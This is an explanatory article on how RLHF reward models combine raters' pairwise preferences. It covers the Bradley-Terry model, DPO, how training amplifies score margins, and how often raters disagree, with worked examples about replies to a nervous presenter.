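# How Reward Models Combine Raters' Pairwise Preferences, and Whether Those Preferences Are Stable

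## What is a rater's comparison used for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model fitted to human judgements of responses. The reward model, usually a language model with a numerical output, gives each response to a prompt a single score. The people who make the judgements are called raters. Most of their judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt.

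Developers use RLHF because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the problem of combining raters' judgements in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They say RLHF is appealing because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it formally.

### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply acknowledges the stress, suggests running through the talk once and choosing one or two main points, and then gives the user permission to rest. Reasonable people will disagree about which is better.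 Someone who wants reassurance will probably prefer the second, while someone who wants to get back to the slides may find the sympathy a waste of time. No fact settles which reply is better, as one would if the user had asked who the president was.

A pretrained language model only continues text. Before a rater sees this prompt, developers fine-tune the model to answer questions, using example instructions with good answers. They then draw a prompt from a collection and sample two responses to it, preferably from the model they are training or a closely related one. Models phrase things differently, so comparisons of one model family's responses are a less reliable guide to another's.

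Raters also read instructions, long documents agreed on by developers and the companies that supply raters. These set priorities and cover corner cases. An instruction to favour empathy would largely decide the choice about the panicking speaker in advance, but if the instructions don't mention tone, raters have to rely on their own temperament. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

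Suppose the rater picks the warm reply. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as one record. Many thousands of these records make up the reward model's training set. Developers build the reward model by taking a base model, often the same one they have just taught to answer questions, and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score. They then adjust the model's parameters until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one response being preferred to another equal the difference between their scores.

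The fitted reward model is useful because it can score responses that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues point out that it has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a much larger population of users.

In the last stage the language model generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this process would drag the model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, slightly simplified, training maximises

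E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' distributions over responses lie. The tilt strength β sets how strongly training shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. (Lambert multiplies the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so in his book a larger β means a weaker shift.) If training finds the exact optimum, the result is

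π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

If the warm reply scores one point above the blunt one, and the starting model was equally likely to produce either, the trained model produces the warm reply about 2.7 times as often as the blunt one at β = 1 and about 20 times as often at β = 3. A modest preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to produce the preferred reply almost every time.

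### Why comparisons and not marks out of ten

Marks out of ten look more informative than a choice between two responses, but they are hard to compare across raters because raters don't share a scale. A strict rater's six may express the same opinion as a generous rater's eight. When a rater compares two responses, their strictness affects both equally, so it doesn't change which one they choose.

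Some experimental evidence supports the practice, though it is old. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano et al. (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to a reward function. People guided the agents by comparing short video clips of their behaviour. In some domains, they found this easier than giving an absolute numerical score, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning what they wanted. This finding about clips of simulated motion may not carry over to advice for a nervous speaker.

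According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data. If a dataset begins with ratings, its makers can convert them into comparisons, for instance by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly selected lower-rated one. The reward model still receives a chosen and a rejected response.

A relative judgement carries no absolute standard, so a "chosen" answer is not necessarily correct. When both answers to a prompt are poor, one is still chosen, and the record does not distinguish this case from a choice between two excellent answers. Lambert does not regard this as fatal, since a model can still learn from the less bad of two wrong answers.

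### What the record leaves out

The strength of a rater's preference is the first information to be discarded. Raters often answer on a graded scale. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude assistant, the scale had eight points, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. The developers reduced each answer to a binary label before fitting the reward model. The label would be the same whether a rater found a blunt reply cruel or only very slightly preferred a warm one.

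The standard record also has no field for the rater's reasons, though some interfaces let raters write notes. A rater might choose the warm reply because it is sympathetic, gives more practical advice, or is longer. The reward model learns whatever features distinguish chosen from rejected responses across the whole dataset, including features that no rater would give as a reason. Length is the best-known example, and Lambert lists it among the recurrent biases in preference data.

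The rater's identity matters most when people disagree. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual approach treats raters as interchangeable, and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth. Suppose ten raters judge the presentation replies and six choose the warm one. If the developer keeps all ten records, the data preserve the six-to-four split but don't show whether the four dissenters consistently prefer blunt replies across prompts or were just in a hurry. If the developer takes a majority vote first, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent deployments do, a six-to-four split is recorded the same way as a unanimous choice.

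For some prompts the loss is harmless. When one summary of a news story contains a false date and the other does not, the four dissenters probably missed it, and pooling the answers corrects their error. The loss matters for the presentation prompt because the dissenters there have made no mistake.

### How the method reached chat assistants

In earlier systems, people scored an agent's individual actions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced those scores with comparisons between "trajectory segments", which are short stretches of behaviour. In the paper's formal setting, a human overseer's choices between segments take the place of the reward that the environment would normally supply. Christiano et al. needed feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, and taught some new behaviours with about an hour of human time.

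A 2019 project then applied the idea to text by fine-tuning language models on human preferences, but the raters rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to fix this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts, and they defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. They trained the raters in detail, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters and researchers agreed. On a subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the standard was their own judgement, and that they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

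The project collected 64,832 comparisons and used essentially the pipeline described above. People preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for their summaries over the reference summaries by about five percentage points, leaving it at about 65% for the larger RLHF model, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

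OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to general instructions in 2022, with a reward model trained on comparisons for some 33,000 prompts. When the company released ChatGPT at the end of that year, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. In 2023 a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) removed the separate reward model but still used raters' comparisons, training the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

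### Where human comparisons remain in use

RLHF was once nearly all that developers did to a model after pretraining, but by 2026 it is one of several stages. Lambert divides the work into instruction tuning, which teaches the format of question and answer; preference training, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Verifiable rewards have replaced raters' comparisons where a program can do the checking, chiefly in mathematics and code, and this kind of reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent growth in computing used after pretraining. No program can check a reply to the panicking speaker's prompt in this way, so that prompt is still handled by preference training.

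A language model often makes the comparison instead of a human rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses, a model reads two responses together with a principle from a written list and picks the better one. Its choice enters the dataset as a rater's would, and the remaining steps are the same. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

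He also offers a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Human errors are scattered, whereas an AI judge makes the same error consistently, for example by favouring responses it wrote. The rule is useful, but it treats disagreement between raters as noise, which is the point in dispute for a prompt like the presentation one.

Rewards can also come from a rubric, a list of requirements for a particular prompt that an AI judge applies to each response. One of Lambert's examples, about a museum exhibition, requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and engaging language. Rubrics spread in 2024 and 2025, and they now bring meaningful gains in areas such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Some rubrics still depend on raters' comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with models that handle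 both images and text, describes a system that generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, tests whether each one recovers the original preference, and revises or discards those that fail. According to Halpern and colleagues, written principles also depend on people's preferences, since somebody has to combine different views about which principles to include and what to do when two of them conflict.

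The amount of human comparison data still used to train the leading models is unknown. Academic experiments find that AI-labelled comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. His experience is mainly with open models, and the closed developers publish little that would confirm or correct his account. NVIDIA has documented using both human and AI-labelled comparisons, and some studies find that it works best to send difficult items to people and the rest to an AI judge. Consumer products also collect human comparisons by showing users two answers and asking which is better, although some companies use these responses only to evaluate models. No open model yet comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. It seems safe to say that developers no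 longer rely only on human comparisons but still use them, particularly for questions of tone and judgement.

Where raters' comparisons are used, the presentation prompt raises three separate questions. The first is how to combine the choices. If six raters in ten prefer the warm reply, that split has to be turned into scores, and different methods can favour different responses. The second is whether the choices are stable. Even a fair method would be using unreliable data if the same raters chose differently next month, or after a small change in the instructions. The third is whether the choices reflect what the user would want. Even if they are stable and fairly combined, they come from ten people doing a particular job, who may be nothing like the person with the presentation tomorrow.

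## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn comparisons into scores?

Written as a formula, the Bradley-Terry assumption about two responses A and B to the same prompt is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The margin is the difference between the two scores, and it can be any number. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a probability. A margin of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the margin grows. The formula can also convert a probability back into a margin. If 75% of raters choose the warm reply for the panicking speaker and 25% choose the blunt one, the odds are 3 to 1, and the margin is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

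### Where the formula comes from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players from their results. He gave each player a positive number for strength, and set a player's chance of winning to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1. A reward model's score is the logarithm of such a strength. The study of paired comparisons then made little progress for about a quarter of a century, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it took their names.

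In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. His model assumes that the strength of these impressions varies along a bell curve. If it instead follows the Gumbel (double-exponential) distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes.

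Another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that, roughly, the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If raters with three replies to choose from would pick the warm one 45% of the time and the blunt one 15% of the time, then without the third reply they should pick the warm one 75% of the time. Luce accepted that the axiom may not hold for complex choices, which people make by first sorting the options into groups. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), Christiano et al. justified the model by Luce's rule when they adopted it for comparing video clips in 2017. The model's many derivations help to explain its popularity, but none of them is evidence that people judge chatbot replies this way.

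### Fitting scores to choices

A developer has the choices and needs the scores. The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one record, the model's probability of the choice that the rater made is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Multiplying these probabilities over the whole dataset gives the likelihood, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum to minimise. Each record adds

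loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Papers on RLHF use both forms, and Lambert shows that they are equal. The sign is easy to get wrong. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) prints the second form without the minus sign in the exponent. Minimising that version would train a reward model to favour the responses that raters rejected.

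| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the size of the loss's gradient, which determines how much training changes the scores. Each record pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by the same amount, which is the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. The scores therefore move a lot when the model had given the rater's choice a low probability, and hardly at all when that probability was already close to 1.

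When raters disagree about a pair, their records move the scores in opposite directions. Suppose four raters compare the two replies and three choose the warm one. If p is the model's current probability for the warm reply, the three records raise its score by 3 × (1 − p) in total, and the fourth lowers it by p. These changes cancel at p = 75%, the share of raters who chose the warm reply. The scores then stop changing, with the warm reply's score 1.10 higher than the other's.

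Every record has the same kind of label, so a weak preference affects training as much as a strong one. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta tried to restore some of the lost information by subtracting a term from the score margin. The term was larger when the rater had expressed a stronger preference, which trained the model to put a wider gap between the two scores. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

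### What two win rates imply about a third

Let the warm reply be A, the blunt one B, and a third reply, which only tells the speaker to search for advice online, C. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the score margin for each pair is 1.10. A's score is then 2.20 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 90% of raters will prefer A to C. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1.

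The model has now predicted the result for a pair that nobody has compared, and it could be wrong. If raters then compare A with C, and either 70% or 97% of them prefer A, no three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that derives the Bradley-Terry model solely from the rule that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If odds multiply, their logarithms add, and for the logarithms to add along every chain, each one has to be a difference between two scores.

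The 90% prediction can fail even when each rater is consistent, because the disagreement between raters may not have the structure that the model requires. Suppose half the raters rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, a quarter rank them C, A, B, and the remaining quarter B, C, A. Then 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, as before, but only 50% prefer A to C.

### Only differences count

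Adding 10 to every score leaves all the margins, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. So a reply about the presentation that scores 4 isn't necessarily better written than a summary of a news story that scores 2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this freedom to shift scores as a well-known gap in what comparisons can determine. Some developers shift the scores to average zero for convenience, but this adds no information.

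Doubling all the scores would change a predicted preference probability of 75% to 90%, so the difference between two scores has a definite meaning in the model, even though the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

Unanimous pairs have no finite solution. If all four raters choose the warm reply, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and would reach its minimum only at a predicted probability of 100%, which requires an infinite margin. Hamilton and colleagues give L. R. Ford's condition for fitted strengths to stay finite. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once.

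Data for reward models rarely come close to meeting this condition. Often only one rater judges a pair, so there is no disagreement to record. Taking a majority vote before fitting the model creates the same problem, because it turns a split vote into a single win. In practice, training stops well before the scores become extreme. Lambert says developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Training also can't freely adjust one score at a time, because the same network produces them all.

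### How a network scores replies that nobody has compared

In a league table, each player has a separate score, which can be learned only from that player's matches. This works well when there are few players and many matches. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' comparisons. By 2024 it had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, and each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average.

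In a reward model's dataset, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires the number of comparisons to grow at least in proportion to N log N. If each response had its own separate score, there would be no way to tell from the data how the winner of one pair compares with the winner of another, and a newly generated response would have no score.

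Sports analysts face a similar problem when they want to rate a team before it has played. In the 1970s, statisticians began predicting a team's strength from features such as its composition or funding. A reward model does the same with text. Its language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. When a rater picks the warm reply, training changes the weights, which also changes the score of every other response with similar features. If raters across thousands of prompts favour replies that are longer or that acknowledge the user's distress, replies to new prompts with those features will score higher before anyone has judged them.

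Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a suitable neural network that reads fixed embeddings will recover the true scores, up to an added constant. The proof assumes that true scores exist, that the embeddings contain whatever determines them, and that the scores vary smoothly from one embedding to the next. It also requires that not too many of the comparisons involve lopsided pairs, for which a tiny error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the difference between the two scores. The theorem therefore supports using a network for sparse data, but it doesn't establish whether raters with different tastes share one true score.

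The same paper questions the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two answers sampled from one model for one prompt are often similar in quality and therefore hard to rank, while answers to different prompts differ more on average. In the experiments, reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts did better, especially where the same-prompt answers were close in quality. However, the preferences came from an existing reward model, which can score any text, rather than from human raters. A person might find it hard to judge whether advice about a presentation is better than a summary of a news story.

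### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also argue that reward models don't need the Bradley-Terry model. They require only order consistency, which means that the better of two responses gets the higher score. For three responses ranked from worst to best, scores of 1, 2 and 3 would work as well as 1, 20 and 300. If only the order matters, a reward model doesn't have to estimate the probability of each choice accurately, so a simpler method is enough.

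Their alternative treats the two responses in a pair separately. It labels each one "chosen" or "rejected" and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the response's embedding. The classifier's output, before conversion to a probability, is the score. Any standard classification algorithm works, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a model that scores both responses and subtracts one score from the other.

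The team tested both approaches in 2024 in more than 12,000 runs. They used three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and prompts from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The stand-in reward model supplied the labels, and the team added errors to them. They then generated 500 responses to each test prompt, took the one the newly trained reward model scored highest, and checked how highly the stand-in scored it. The classifiers usually did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

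This method of testing uses only the order of the scores, since the top response out of 500 is the same however large its lead, so the argument holds for that use. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the size of each margin also affects how far training shifts the model. Two reward models with identical rankings can then produce assistants that behave quite differently.

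### How training amplifies a margin

As the previous section set out, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)), so training multiplies the starting odds between any two responses by exp(β × margin). If the starting model was equally likely to give the warm reply and the blunt one, the margin of 1.10 produces odds of 3 to 1 at β = 1, which happens to match the raters' own split. At β = 5 the odds are 3⁵ to 1, so the model gives the blunt reply, which a quarter of raters preferred, only once for every 243 warm replies.

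Smaller majorities grow too. At β = 5, a 60% win rate becomes 88% of the trained model's output, and a 55% win rate becomes 73%. Errors grow in the same proportion, so overestimating a margin by 0.2 at the same β multiplies the odds by an extra factor of about 2.7. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that mistakes that look minor in the reward model can become serious after training.

The trained odds also depend on the starting model. If it produced the blunt reply a hundred times as often as the warm one, the trained odds of warm to blunt at β = 1 would be 3 to 100, and the blunt reply would remain the usual answer despite its lower score. At β = 5, the odds would be 243 to 100. These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

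### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by reading the same formula backwards. If a reward model determines the ideal trained model, then a trained model also reveals the scores for which it would be ideal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

where π is the model in training. A response's score is high if the model has become much more likely to produce it than it was at the start. The term c(x) depends on the prompt alone. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so c(x) cancels. What remains is the familiar loss with a new margin inside it:

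margin = (1/β) · [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Rafailov and colleagues use the inverse convention, so their β corresponds to 1/β here. Training on each record makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger adjustment when the model's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. The researchers found that the language model could degenerate without that weighting. In their tests, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO performed at least as well as the usual form of RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue. Those models are small and old by present standards, but the derivation does not depend on their size.

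DPO does not use a separate reward model, but it keeps the assumption behind one. For the same two replies, with equal starting probabilities and a 75% win rate, the DPO loss is lowest when the implied margin is 1.10. As before, this means odds of 3 to 1 at β = 1 and 243 to 1 at β = 5.

DPO also has the problem with unanimous pairs, and more severely. The implied margin for such a pair is infinite, which drives the rejected response's probability to zero at any finite β. Azar et al. warned in 2023 that DPO could overfit badly in these cases. Ordinary RLHF has some protection if its reward model stops at a moderate margin, because the penalty then limits how far the language model can move.

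### What the model takes for granted

A single score per response implies a scale that all raters share. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that every response has a fixed true value, that each rater perceives this value with a personal bias, and that the rater picks whichever response seems better. The same formula also follows if each individual rater is unpredictable. A 75% win rate for a warm reply could therefore mean that every rater would choose it three times out of four, or that three-quarters of raters always choose it and the rest never do, and the fitted scores would be the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin et al. that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Lambert and colleagues say one of the field's unexamined assumptions is that a single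 model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences, and they note that economists disagree about whether such aggregation is possible.

The model also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every rater and every prompt. The choice of distribution matters little in the middle of the range. If the worked example had used Thurstone's bell curve, two win rates of 75% would have implied 91% for the third pair instead of 90%, and Hamilton and colleagues say that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Their predictions differ more at the extremes. If the two win rates were 99%, Bradley-Terry would predict an upset in the third pair about once in ten thousand comparisons, and Thurstone's model would predict one fewer than twice in a million. Uneven noise is probably a greater worry for reward models. If raters rush through one kind of prompt, the win rates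 for those prompts move towards 50%, just as they would if the responses were close in quality, and the model can't separate the two causes.

Maximum likelihood treats each record as independent, but one rater may supply hundreds of records and bring the same tastes to all of them. Lambert and colleagues add that a rater's preferences may shift over a long session. Records from the same prompt are also related. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled those pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their effect.

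Finally, the model can't represent cycles, because it gives each reply a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the model's assumptions and adds that real data often violate them. Cycles can arise when different qualities stand out in different comparisons. A rater might prefer a warm reply to a blunt one for its tone, the blunt reply to a long checklist for its brevity, and the checklist to the warm reply for its practical detail. If 60% of raters share each of these preferences, and each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores for the three replies are identical. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 60%.

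The Bradley-Terry model can fit comparison data well even if raters don't have scores in their heads. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the model holds exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this without raters by taking every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The score then measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one.

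When the assumptions fail, training still produces scores, without any warning. Pukdee and colleagues show that the predictions from these scores are as close as the model can get to the true win rates, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. For the three groups of consistent raters described earlier, the true win rates were 75%, 75% and 50%. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores predict 58%, 58% and 67%, which is wrong for every pair. If raters never compare A with C, the scores match the other two win rates exactly but predict 90% for A and C, where the true rate is 50%. The developer's choice of which pairs to show therefore influences the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that, with unlimited data and a score free to vary for each response, the fitted scores rank the responses by their Borda score,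 which is a response's average win rate against the responses it could be compared with.

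## Which response wins when raters disagree?

The method for combining choices matters only if raters disagree. Published agreement rates show that they often do, though the rates measure several different things.

### How often raters disagree

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters they hired about 63% of the time on average. This figure doesn't measure how often raters agreed with one another. The researchers calculated it afterwards, having neither screened raters for agreement nor, for the most part, told them what to count as helpful or harmful.

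Other papers measured agreement differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, and compared their agreement with that of raters who weighed both in a single choice. *TaP* (2025) reports an agreement rate for 300 randomly selected comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average share of raters who sided with the majority in datasets where several raters judged each pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects some of the oldest figures, including one from a project in which people picked the best of four texts, where random choice would give 25% agreement.

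| Data | Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts | 2020 | Researchers with each other | 60% |
| Best of four texts | 2020 | Researchers with raters | 38% or 46%, depending on the task |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 2020 | Researchers with raters | 77% |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Researchers with raters | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, separate judgements | 2023 | Raters with each other | 69% (helpfulness), 67% (safety) |
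| *Safe RLHF*, single judgement | 2023 | Raters with each other | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | 2020 | Average share siding with the majority | 84% |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Average share siding with the majority | 74% |
| MultiPref | 2024 | Average share siding with the majority | 63% |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Raters with each other | Almost 80% |

An agreement rate in the low 60s, in percent, means that raters often disagree. If three-quarters of raters prefer one response on every pair, two raters picked at random agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The average would be the same if raters were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, but the two cases are very different for a reward model.

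A majority share from a small panel is also weak evidence of agreement by itself, because small groups often split unevenly by chance. Four raters tossing coins would produce an average majority share of 69%. MultiPref's average, with four raters per pair, is lower than that, possibly because its raters could call a tie.

Rater agreement varies much more between individual pairs than between averages. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters judged 23 pairs, and their agreement on the better response ranged from 40% to 100%. The researchers chose 21 of the pairs because AI models disagreed about them, so the range doesn't show how common disagreement among raters is.

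In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed. They counted a pair as contested if raters chose different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters chose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Formatting, literary taste and ambiguous prompts were also frequent causes. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers assigned these causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that most disagreement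 isn't due to carelessness.

Raters can also appear to agree because the responses they compare are too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values. A user struggling with a loss, for example, might want a reply that draws on religious faith or one that doesn't. Choices varied widely within every country. Yet when the researchers sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values. Raters who would prefer such a response usually can't choose it, so their disagreement doesn't appear in the dataset.

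### Why the scores follow average win rates

In their survey, Halpern and colleagues prove that fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, or average win rate. The proof needs little more than the gradient from the previous section. It considers one prompt and assumes that the developer knows the true win rate for every pair of responses, that the developer can give each response any score, and that both responses in a comparison come from the same pool.

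**Step 1.** Let p be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, and let q be the model's prediction of that share, σ(r(y) − r(z)). A win pushes y's score up by 1 − q and a loss pushes it down by q, so the net push is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

**Step 2.** At the best fit, the pushes on each score cancel. For every response y, the model's predictions may be too high against some opponents and too low against others, but on average they match the true win rates:

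average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z) = Borda(y)

**Step 3.** The left-hand side depends on y only through its score, r(y). A higher r(y) raises the predicted win rate against every opponent, and so raises the average. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The averages cover the same opponents only if each response is sometimes compared with itself. This comparison counts as a tie, which adds the same amount to both sides of the equation in step 2.

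Zermelo found the equation in step 2, and several people, including Bradley and Terry, later rediscovered it. They all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model described the data. The proof above does not depend on that assumption, so it applies to raters who disagree in any pattern. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result into the study of RLHF. Its version adds a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite when raters are unanimous. The penalty only adds a term that rises with r(y), so step 3 still works.

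Real reward models have limited data and a network that can't set each score freely, so they approximate the Borda ranking at best.

### The favourite that comes second

For the panicking speaker, let A now be a very sympathetic reply, B a practical plan that opens with one kind sentence, and C the blunt reply. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% dislike being comforted and rank them B, C, A. Each pair comes up equally often.

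| Reply | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and 60% of raters rank it first. Yet B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A in 58% of comparisons, but B actually wins 40%. The model also predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time and that B will beat C 82% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, but each response's predicted win rates have the correct average, as step 2 requires. For example, A's predicted win rates of 42% against B and 78% against C average 60%, which is its actual average win rate.

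B leads because of C. Everyone prefers B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C, and this difference outweighs B's loss to A. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have come first with 60% of the votes. B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled replies. A reply that nobody ranks first can therefore determine which of the other two wins, depending on how often the language model produces it.

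Training then enlarges B's small lead. If the starting model produced all three replies equally often, the ideal trained model at β = 5 would give B about 82% of the time and A about 18%.

There is a good case for B, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability, which tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to. An assistant that behaves the same way with millions of people might do well to avoid replies that 40% of them find worst.

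One argument against B is that 60% of raters preferred A when they saw the two side by side, yet A loses because of comparisons with a third reply. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic complaint that rewarding broad, middling approval favours bland responses over distinctive ones, which attract both strong support and strong opposition. If this happens on every prompt, the assistant could end up giving replies that everyone tolerates but few would pick as their favourite.

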